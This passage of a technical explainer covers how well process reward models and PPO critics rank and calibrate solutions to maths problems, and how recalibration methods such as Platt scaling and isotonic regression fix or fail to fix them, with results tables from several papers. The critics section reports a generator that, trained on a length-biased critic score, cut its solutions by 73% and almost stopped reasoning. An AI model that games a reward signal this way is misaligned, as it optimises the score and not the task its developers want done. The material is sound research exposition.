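| No verifier, one solution | 24.4 | 18.4 | 37.4 |
| ORM | 38.2 | 28.2 | 43.2 |
| Squared error on 0-or-1 labels | 38.4 | 34.0 | 38.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 42.0 | 37.0 | 39.8 |
| Ranking, $\zeta=2$ | 41.2 | 35.0 | 51.4 |
| Ranking, $\zeta=4$ | 44.6 | 39.0 | 47.8 |

The ranking loss's largest gain over cross-entropy is 11.6 points, with Llama-3-70B. With the other two generators, it beats cross-entropy at $\zeta=4$ but is slightly worse at $\zeta=2$. The margin seems to matter more than the comparison itself. In a separate run on slightly less data, the ranking loss without a margin reached only 36.4%, 28.0% and 46.6%, below cross-entropy for two of the three generators.

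The method also discards the difficulty term $Q_0$, the log-odds that the generator solves the problem from scratch. In Li and Li's theory, correct steps should score above $Q_0$ and incorrect ones below it. In practice they set $Q_0$ to 0 on every problem, which treats the generator as always having a 50% chance of solving it.

In one of Li and Li's examples, Llama-3-70B solves a routine equation and makes an algebra mistake in the fourth step. Converted to probabilities, the ranking PRM's scores are 0.42, 0.49 and 0.48 for the three correct steps and 0.004 for the mistake. The cross-entropy PRM's scores fall only from 0.85 to 0.63 at the mistake. The ranking PRM separates the correct steps from the mistake far more clearly, but 0.48 looks too low for the probability of success after three correct steps on an easy equation. When Li and Li measured success rates with 32 continuations per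 step from a similar 70-billion-parameter model, correct steps generally had rates above 0.5.

### A different base rate

Cross-entropy calibrates scores to the mix of correct and incorrect solutions in the training data. Suppose half of the training solutions were correct, but only 5% are correct in use. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The prior odds in training were 1 to 1, so the solution's likelihood ratio is 9. In use, the prior odds are 1 to 19. Multiplying them by 9 gives odds of 9 to 19, or a probability of 9/28 = 0.32. In general,

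$$\text{logit}(p_\text{new})=\text{logit}(p_\text{old})+\text{logit}(\pi_\text{new})-\text{logit}(\pi_\text{old}).$$

| Score at a 50% base rate | True probability at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 |

The change subtracts 2.94 from the log-odds of every solution, so it does not affect the order within a problem or the pooled AUROC. A base-rate shift therefore leaves AUROC steady on new data but moves all the points of the reliability diagram to one side of the diagonal. If both axes use log-odds, the points lie on a line parallel to the diagonal.

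The calculation assumes fixed likelihood ratios, meaning that the distribution of scores stays the same among correct solutions and among incorrect ones. This holds if a developer balanced the training data by discarding incorrect solutions at random. If the developer balanced each problem separately, the formula still applies, but each problem needs its own correction.

The assumption is less safe when harder problems cause the base rate to fall. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that write out some reasoning about a solution and then judge it correct or incorrect. The study used 15 models with at least 2 billion parameters, including GPT-4o, as both generators and verifiers on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. On harder problems, the verifiers accepted a smaller share of correct solutions,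 but the share of incorrect solutions they accepted showed no clear trend with difficulty.

The likelihood ratio of an acceptance is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. If the false positive rate stays at 30% and the true positive rate falls from 95% to 70%, the ratio drops from 3.2 to 2.3. Correcting only for the base rate would then leave the scores too high. Zhou and colleagues suggest that verifiers often work out their own answers and compare them with the solutions' answers. On hard problems, the verifiers' answers are more likely to be wrong, so they reject more correct solutions. On hard natural-language problems, the average of the true positive and true negative rates fell below 50%, so acceptance was evidence that a solution was wrong.

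### A change of generator

In experiments, Park and colleagues showed how wrong a PRM's probabilities can be when the PRM has no information about the generator. Changing the generator can also worsen the ranking, because some generators' mistakes are harder to recognise than others'.

Zhou and colleagues measured how often verifiers rejected incorrect solutions from different generators. They used only problems that every generator had answered incorrectly at least once, so that easier problems could not explain the differences. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The pattern held for nearly all verifiers and in all three domains. In the cases they examined, weak generators' solutions contradicted themselves, while strong generators' solutions made an early mistake and then followed from it consistently.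 Verifiers also accepted correct solutions by strong generators slightly more often, with true positive rates approaching 100%.

These figures imply that the same verdict has a different likelihood ratio for each generator. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of the weaker generator's correct solutions and all of the stronger one's. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance is then 0.90/0.32 = 2.8 for the weaker generator and 1/0.83 = 1.2 for the stronger. If the weaker generator solves 30% of the problems and the stronger solves 80%, acceptance raises the probability that a solution is correct from 0.30 to 0.55 for the weaker generator and from 0.80 to 0.83 for the stronger. The AUROC of the verdicts is 0.79 for the weaker generator and 0.59 for the stronger. A simple base-rate shift would not lower the AUROC, and no single adjustment to the scores would restore the lost ranking.

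Stronger verifiers may not help as much as expected. GPT-4o's advantage over a 7-billion-parameter verifier shrank as the generator got stronger, because both verifiers missed most of the stronger generator's errors. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are out of date, but the result concerns the models' relative strength and could recur with newer ones.

How much a verifier helps also depends on whose solutions it judges. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions. It measured verifier gain, which is the precision of the accepted solutions minus the generator's accuracy. For recent reasoning models, the gain was largest when the verifier judged solutions from other model families, smaller for solutions from its own family and close to zero for its own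 solutions. Better problem-solvers accepted more incorrect solutions from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

A likely reason is that related models make the same mistakes, so a verifier accepts wrong solutions that it would have produced itself. Lu and colleagues found that the gain fell as the generator's and verifier's solutions became more alike. They also suggest that some models leave little for a verifier to catch because they check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% by DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

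Generator strength could explain part of the family effect. A strong verifier is stronger than the average model from another family, and Zhou and colleagues found that weaker generators' errors are easier to catch. A comparison between families should therefore use generators of similar strength.

### Labels that measure something else

Noise in the labels affects the two properties differently depending on whether it is biased. The fraction of successful rollouts is an unbiased estimate of the success probability, so its errors average out over many similar prefixes. With limited data they make the scores less accurate, which hurts ranking too, but they don't push the scores in any one direction. Random mistakes by the answer checker are biased. If it reverses a share $\epsilon$ of the labels, a model that fits them perfectly gives a solution with probability $p$ the score

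$$\epsilon+(1-2\epsilon)p.$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.86 and a probability of 0.05 becomes 0.14. The order is unchanged, but the scores are too close to 0.5.

Lucky guesses add to the upward bias of Math-Shepherd's hard labels. On a question with four options, a generator guessing at random still picks the right one about 25% of the time, so its prefix gets a label of 1 90% of the time. A good prefix with a 60% chance of success gets that label 99.9% of the time. A PRM would have to learn this small difference to rank the two prefixes correctly.

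Labels for whether a step is valid can differ from whether the solution succeeds, in both directions. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* that a later step can repair an error, and that a correct answer can follow from invalid steps. PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset of Lightman and colleagues, has no labels after the first error, while automatic pipelines usually label every step after it as wrong.

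Gan and colleagues instead model both errors and repairs. If step $t$ introduces an error with probability $\alpha_t$ and repairs an existing one with probability $\beta_t$, the probability $g_t$ that the reasoning contains no unresolved error is

$$g_t=(1-\alpha_t)\,g_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(1-g_{t-1}).$$

With $\alpha_t=0.05$ and no repairs, $g_t$ falls to 0.36 after 20 steps, as in the tree-search example. If each step also repairs an existing error with probability 0.2, $g_t$ levels off at 0.80. A PRM trained on labels that rule out repairs should therefore underrate long solutions by generators that correct themselves. A group of low-scoring but correct solutions containing words such as "wait" would be evidence of this.

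The researchers compared a PRM trained on 20% of PRM800K with one trained on final outcomes. The table shows best-of-N accuracy on MATH500, averaged over five values of N from 8 to 128.

| Generator | One solution | PRM trained on step labels | PRM trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 43.6 | 57.2 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.8 | 76.0 | 77.9 |
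| Qwen3-4B | 77.4 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.2 | 79.9 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 51.6 | 46.0 | 62.4 |

The last generator learned from DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning, in which self-correction is common. Selecting among its solutions with the step-labelled PRM was worse than choosing at random, so the mismatch damaged ranking as well as calibration. But the two PRMs also trained on different solutions, which could explain part of the gap. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had many more step labels, reached 61.0% on this generator, so step labels don't always fail there.

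Each kind of label suits a different task. When Gan and colleagues trained their own model on outcome labels alone rather than both kinds of label, best-of-N accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, but the score on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in solutions, fell by 9.6 points.

### Critics in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning provides much of the evidence on value models that track difficulty but rank poorly within a problem. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the generator writes solutions while a value model, the critic, predicts the final reward at every token. PPO then makes a token more likely if the solution's reward is higher than the critic predicted, and less likely if it is lower. Because the critic makes each prediction before the generator picks the token, subtracting the prediction from the reward reduces noise in the update without changing its average.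 A critic that tracks only the difficulty of each problem is therefore still useful for training.

It can also look good on the usual measure of critic quality, explained variance, which is

$$1-\frac{\text{Var}(Y-S)}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

for outcome $Y$ and prediction $S$. In the collection with success rates of 95% and 5%, the outcome has a variance of 0.25. Predicting each problem's success rate leaves a variance of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The explained variance is 0.81, although the within-problem AUROC is 0.5.

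The critic in *SPPO* (2026) scores only the prompt. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with success rates measured over 64 samples. The measured rates clustered near 0 and 1, while the predictions stayed nearer the middle. Predictions with this narrower spread can still be calibrated, because a critic that can't accurately predict a problem's difficulty should avoid extreme scores. Calibrated predictions with this correlation would have a standard deviation about 0.64 times that of the measured rates.

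An ordinary critic also reads the partial solution, but this doesn't ensure that it can compare continuations. *VinePPO* (2024) tested a 7-billion-parameter critic on MATH by sampling five possible next steps from the same prefix and measuring each step's success rate with 256 rollouts. For most of training, the critic scored the best step highest about as often as chance would predict, then improved slightly. Yet critics in the study had explained variances of 0.7 to 0.9. Estimates from a few rollouts per step reliably found the best one, so the steps were different enough to tell apart.

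Newer critics have the same weakness. *Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang et al., 2026) tested PPO critics for Qwen3 models against values estimated from 256 rollouts. Near the end of a solution, the critic ranked a prefix from a successful solution above one from a failed solution 78% of the time. But when picking the best of several prefixes from solutions to the same problem, it scored only about 15% on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect.

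The researchers then gave the critic other solutions to the same problem, labelled correct or incorrect, and the two figures rose to 94% and 50%. Removing the labels erased most of the gain in the generator's accuracy after training. A lack of information about the problem therefore seems to cause much of the weakness, at least for critics of this size. This remedy needs an answer checker to label the examples, so it helps in training but not on new problems.

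Wang and colleagues tested whether a critic's score rises and falls with the success rate over the course of a solution. They measured the success rate at nine points in each solution, using 128 continuations per point. For a PPO critic trained with Qwen3-8B-Base, the score moved in the same direction as the success rate between points 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. In one example, the generator wrongly concluded that an equation had only one solution, and the measured success rate fell by 0.99 while the critic's score rose by 0.04.

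The loss function explains little of this failure. With the generator held fixed, critics trained with squared error were right about the direction 50.5% of the time, and critics trained with cross-entropy 50.7%. A critic that adds up a contribution from each token, following the log-odds identity, reached 52.7%. This is still close to chance, but reinforcement learning with this design raised the generator's average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks from 37.5% to 45.9%. A small improvement in tracking may be enough to help training, since PPO averages over very many tokens.

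The strongest results for a critic come from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*. They trained a critic for Qwen3-4B-Base on about 560,000 labelled solutions, then tested it on 1,024 solutions to 128 problems, cut off at different lengths. After 256 tokens, its pooled AUROC was already 0.958, but its within-problem AUROC was close to chance. Within-problem AUROC rose to 0.60 after 1,024 tokens and 0.84 after 4,096, and was at least as high for long prefixes that had not yet reached an answer. Ranking shorter solutions first gave only 0.58.

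The AUROC at 256 tokens may be low because the attempts at a problem have hardly diverged by then. In that case, their true success probabilities are nearly equal, and even a perfect value model would have an AUROC near 0.5. The tests in *VinePPO* and by Liang and colleagues are stricter on this point because they compare scores with measured success rates instead of final outcomes. Together, the results suggest that a well-trained critic can rank long attempts at the same problem, but that choosing between individual next steps remains much harder.

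Li and colleagues' critic also ranked solutions well but was poorly calibrated. Over nine checkpoints from the same training run, the threshold that best separated correct from incorrect solutions ranged from 0.46 to 1.08, even though a probability can't exceed 1. Among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones scored lower, with a correlation of −0.43. This bias had little effect on ranking, but when the researchers used the raw score as the reward in training, the generator shortened its solutions by 73% within 100 steps and almost stopped reasoning.

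## Recalibrating a value model, and what that cannot repair

Recalibration suits a critic that ranks solutions well but whose scores are on the wrong scale. It uses labelled data to adjust a trained model's scores to match observed success frequencies. The simplest methods fit one or two numbers and keep the scores in the same order. More flexible methods can change the order, which may improve or worsen the ranking.

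### The procedure

The developer first chooses the generator, its sampling settings and the kind of problems the system will face, because success probability depends on all three. The labelled examples should also match what the system will score. The system scores bare problems when it sets a sampling budget, prefixes during tree search, and winning solutions when it decides whether to abstain after best-of-N. Winning solutions' scores tend to be too high.

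The generator then writes solutions, the value model scores them, and the answer checker labels them. The developer sets aside some problems with all their solutions and fits the adjustment on the rest. Splitting individual solutions at random would put solutions to the same problem on both sides, so a flexible method could learn the success rates of particular problems and look better calibrated than it will be on new problems.

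The developer checks both properties again on the held-out problems, using a reliability diagram and Brier score for calibration, and pooled and within-problem AUROC for ranking. The Brier score should also be lower than that of always predicting the base rate.

### Four simple maps

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling work on the log-odds of a score $s$. With $\sigma$ as the inverse of the logit, the new scores are

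$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(s)}{T}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(s)+b\bigr).$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves scores towards 0 or 1, but no temperature can move a score across 0.5. Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that if every score is above 0.5 but fewer than half of the answers are correct, the ECE stays above 0.5 minus the accuracy at any temperature. Gemma3-1B, a small model in the study, answered 25.5% of a set of science questions correctly, so temperature scaling could not bring its ECE below 0.245. Temperature scaling lowered its ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030.

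Platt scaling works here because $b$ shifts all the log-odds by the same amount. With $a=1$, Platt scaling is the base-rate correction from the previous section, except that the data determine the size of the shift. The map is strictly increasing if $a$ is positive. If the raw scores rank solutions backwards, the fitted $a$ is negative and the map reverses the order.

Isotonic regression fits the best non-decreasing step function. Its usual algorithm sorts the solutions by score and starts with each solution's label as its new score. Wherever a new score is lower than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until none are out of order. Histogram binning divides the range of scores into fixed bins and sets each solution's new score to the fraction of solutions in its bin that are correct.

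The table applies the four methods to the earlier example, in which the solutions scored 0.9 and 0.4 are correct. The parameters of the first two methods are illustrative. Isotonic regression and binning use the four labels.

| Raw score | Correct? | Temperature, $T=2$ | Platt, $a=0.5$, $b=-1$ | Isotonic | Two equal-width bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | No | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
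| 0.4 | Yes | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | No | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **AUROC** (raw: 0.75) | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Isotonic regression raised the AUROC by turning a wrongly ordered pair into a tie. In *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023) prove that, on the data used for fitting, the new ROC curve is the convex hull of the old one, the lowest concave curve that lies nowhere below it, so the AUROC cannot fall. On new data, a tie may instead erase a correct ordering. Across Shen's 22 combinations of model and task, isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, while Platt scaling kept them all.

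Isotonic regression can also produce scores of exactly 0 and 1 from very few solutions, as it does in the table. At a score of 0, the sampling formula requires unlimited samples. Berta and colleagues avoid such scores with Laplace smoothing, which adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each group. Histogram binning can reverse the order of two bins if the higher-scoring one has a lower success rate.

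Measured results agree with the theory. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used 100 labelled solutions to apply Platt scaling to a 27-billion-parameter language model that judged individual steps. The model's ECE fell from 0.211 to 0.015, while its AUROC stayed at 0.940. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling changed the AUROC of seven models by at most 0.003. The AUROC could change because the researchers fitted separate maps for different parts of the data.

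Agnihotri and Kapoor also reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to 0.012 with 100 labelled solutions. People had labelled whether each step was correct, so the result applies to step correctness, not success probability.

### What one map for all problems can change

If correct and incorrect solutions to every problem have the same distribution of scores, the within-problem AUROC is 0.5. Recalibration applies a function to the score, and any function of the score also has the same distribution for both groups, so the AUROC stays at 0.5. Recalibration can make the scores match success frequencies, but best-of-N will still do no better than choosing at random.

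A single recalibration map can repair a fault that occurs at the same scores on every problem. The best-of-N section describes a version of the strict verifier whose top-scoring 1% of solutions are all wrong, while the next 14% are correct 88.6% of the time. Isotonic regression requires that the estimated success rate not fall as the score rises, so it merges the two groups and gives every solution in them a score of 0.83. With ties broken at random, best-of-N accuracy at N = 256 rises from 7% to 83%. Histogram binning with a separate bin for the top 1% would do slightly better, because it would move those solutions to the bottom of the ranking.

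### Maps that use the problem or the step

A recalibration map that also takes the problem as input can add a different constant to the log-odds for each problem. This keeps the order of scores within each problem but can correct the order across problems. A verifier trained on pairs lacks this constant, but a second model that estimates the generator's success rate on each problem could supply it.

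A map that takes depth as input can likewise make prefixes of different lengths comparable. In the tree-search example, each score was $0.8^t$ times the success probability after $t$ steps. A separate map for each depth would recover the true probabilities, and best-first search would no longer abandon the six-step prefix.

A recalibration map that takes solution length as an input can also damage the ranking. Suppose that, among labelled solutions with raw scores near 0.8, 90% of the short ones and 60% of the long ones are correct, but only because most short solutions come from easy problems. The map will raise the scores of short solutions and lower those of long ones. On a single problem where length is unrelated to correctness, it could rank a wrong short solution above a correct long one that had a higher raw score. Best-of-N selection would then get worse even though calibration improved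 over the whole collection.

### How much open PRMs overestimate

Park and colleagues found this overestimation with all six generators they tested. The table gives the ECE of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B before and after they recalibrated it on MATH training problems.

| Generator | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
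| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Before recalibration, overestimation accounted for 71% to 92% of the squared error on MATH500 and at least 97% on AIME. On MATH500, the error was largest for the two Llama models, which are the weakest generators. On AIME, the ECE was smallest for the weakest generator and largest for R1-Qwen-7B, the strongest, which contradicts Park and colleagues' description of larger errors for weaker generators as the general pattern. One possible reason is that a weak generator's attempts at AIME problems contain obvious mistakes, which the PRM scores low, while the stronger models' attempts look sound but usually fail.

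### Quantile regression

Park and colleagues fine-tuned the PRM to predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the rollout success rate. For a prediction $r$, an observed rate $\tilde p$ and a quantile level $\beta$, the loss is

$$\beta\max(0,\tilde p-r)+(1-\beta)\max(0,r-\tilde p).$$

At $\beta=0.1$, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size. If a share $F$ of similar prefixes have success rates below the prediction $r$, the average loss changes with $r$ at a rate of $(1-\beta)F-\beta(1-F)=F-\beta$. The loss is therefore smallest when $F=\beta$, so the best $r$ is the $\beta$ quantile of those prefixes' success rates.

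The fine-tuning uses LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen network, and starts from the PRM's original scores. Because the fine-tuned model reads the problem and the steps, it can lower its scores more on problems that look hard.

In experiments, temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning often helped with weak generators such as Llama-3.2-1B, whose success the process reward model consistently overestimated on MATH500. But calibration maps fitted on MATH typically failed on AIME, where the same raw score goes with a much lower chance of success.

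Agnihotri and Kapoor saw a similar failure with their own judge model after Platt scaling on mathematics answers of mixed difficulty. On hard problems, its scores averaged 0.28 but only 17% of the answers were correct, although its AUROC was still 0.89. They also applied calibration maps fitted on mathematics to four other domains without new labels. ECE fell in all four domains for their judge but rose in all four for the 27-billion-parameter judge.

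The errors in the table come from the 50% quantile, the median, but calibration requires the mean. Suppose 60% of similar-looking prefixes never succeed and 40% always do. The median success rate is 0, but the calibrated score is the mean, 0.4. A model that predicts medians perfectly can therefore still be miscalibrated, and on hard problems it will tend to predict values near zero.

### When a low error is cheap

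The best result in the table, an ECE of 0.004 for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, is weak evidence of a good value model, because this generator succeeds so rarely that a constant score of 0 would do about as well. The Brier score fell from 0.194 to 0.003, and overestimation accounts for only about a sixth of the remaining error. The rest comes from scores that were too low, as one would expect if the model predicts nearly zero everywhere and misses the few promising prefixes.

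Park and colleagues also report a version of calibration error that weights every bin equally, regardless of how many prefixes it contains. For the same generator on AIME, this error was 0.131 after recalibration. On MATH500, it rose from 0.098 to 0.123 for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 0.110 to 0.113 for R1-Qwen-7B. Ordinary ECE still fell for both generators, because recalibration had improved the common scores more than the rare ones.

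### Conditional optimal transport

Separately predicted quantiles can be inconsistent, for example if the predicted 10% quantile is higher than the median. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids this with conditional optimal transport. Optimal transport moves one distribution onto another with the smallest total squared distance. For distributions on a line, this keeps values in order, so the lowest tenth of one distribution goes to the lowest tenth of the other.

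The method learns such a map from PRM scores to rollout success rates, and the map depends on the PRM's internal state for the prefix. For each internal state, it gives a full set of quantiles that can't cross, and a developer can choose any quantile level without retraining. Prefixes with different internal states have different maps, so recalibration can change their order.

The table shows the average change in Brier score compared with raw scores, over the same six generators.

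| PRM | MATH500, transport | MATH500, quantile regression | AIME, transport | AIME, quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | −44% | −25% | −66% | −47% |
| ReasonEval-7B | −18% | −21% | −44% | −36% |
| Math-Shepherd | −6% | +16% | +52% | +62% |

The comparison favours transport in one respect, because the researchers used the mean of its predicted distribution but the median for quantile regression, and the mean minimises a Brier score. Their quantile regression was also simpler than Park and colleagues' method, because it trained a single linear layer and left the PRM unchanged. The MATH500 figures include problems used for fitting, so the AIME figures are the better test.

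With the Qwen PRM, transport helped on AIME but left large errors. The ECE for R1-Qwen-7B fell from 0.77 to 0.42, still too high for setting budgets or deciding when to abstain. Park and colleagues report a raw ECE of 0.51 for the same pair of models, so the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable. With Math-Shepherd, both methods made the AIME scores worse on average. The researchers acknowledge that the results depend on how well the original PRM ranks and how much the new problems differ from those used for fitting.

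For best-of-N, the recalibrated scores determined only the number of samples, and the raw scores determined which answer was chosen. Budgets from raw scores hardly changed as the target success rate rose, and accuracy stayed flat. With transport, budgets covered a much wider range, and accuracy rose as they grew. On MATH500, R1-Qwen-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B came close to their highest accuracy with about a tenth of the 64-sample maximum. As with the earlier budgeting results, a comparison with equal fixed budgets would better test the probabilities.

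### Labels and compute

Platt scaling needs the least data. Agnihotri and Kapoor used about 100 labelled solutions, and Shen used 200 questions. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, found that isotonic regression often worked with as few as 50 answers to arithmetic word problems, but the number needed varied with the difficulty of the dataset.

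Estimating the log-odds of success takes more labels when problems are hard than when about half the solutions are correct. With $n$ independent labels and a success rate of $p$, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is roughly $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. With 100 labels, it is 0.20 at $p=0.5$ but 0.46 at $p=0.05$, where only about five of the solutions are correct. The 95% interval around a 5% success rate then runs from about 2% to 11%. Reducing the standard error to 0.20 would take about 530 labels. Several solutions to the same problem give less information than the same number from different problems.

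Labeling a finished solution takes one run of the answer checker, while labeling a prefix also requires the generator to write continuations. One continuation per prefix is enough for Platt scaling or isotonic regression, because they need only average success rates over many prefixes. Quantile regression needs several, because a single success or failure gives no information about how success probabilities are spread. A collection like that of Park and colleagues therefore takes hundreds of thousands of continuations for each generator. A developer who only wants to set budgets before generation needs labels just for the bare problems. At eight attempts per problem, 500 problems take 4,000 attempts.

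Conditional optimal transport uses the same rollout data along with the PRM's internal states. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald trained a separate map on a single GPU for each pair of generator and PRM, and tuned the network's size and learning rate separately for different models. In both methods, generating the continuations probably takes the most compute.

Noise in the rollouts also widens the spread that quantile regression learns. The PRM that Li and colleagues trained on counts of successful rollouts can avoid this, because its loss accounts for the rollout noise separately. A predicted distribution with mean $\mu$ and concentration $\kappa$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/(\kappa+1)}$, which for $\mu=0.2$ is 0.12 at $\kappa=10$ and 0.04 at $\kappa=100$. A low quantile of this distribution could serve as a cautious estimate for setting budgets.

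### When to keep two scores

After temperature or Platt scaling with a positive slope, best-of-N picks the same solution, so the developer can discard the raw scores. After isotonic regression or binning, the raw scores are still useful for breaking ties. After fine-tuning or conditional transport, the raw and recalibrated scores may order solutions differently, so the developer should compare their within-problem AUROC and best-of-N accuracy on held-out problems. If the raw score selects better solutions, the system can use it to choose the solution and use the recalibrated score to set the budget. LoRA makes it easy to keep both scores because it leaves the original PRM's weights unchanged.

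A developer with labelled data should choose the value model that ranks better and recalibrate it. In the experiments of Park and colleagues, ReasonEval-7B was better calibrated than the Qwen PRM before any adjustment, but it selected worse answers. With 64 samples from Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500, ReasonEval-7B picked a correct answer 75.0% of the time and the Qwen PRM 85.4%, while a single sample was correct 79.9% of the time. After fine-tuning, the Qwen PRM was also the better calibrated of the two.
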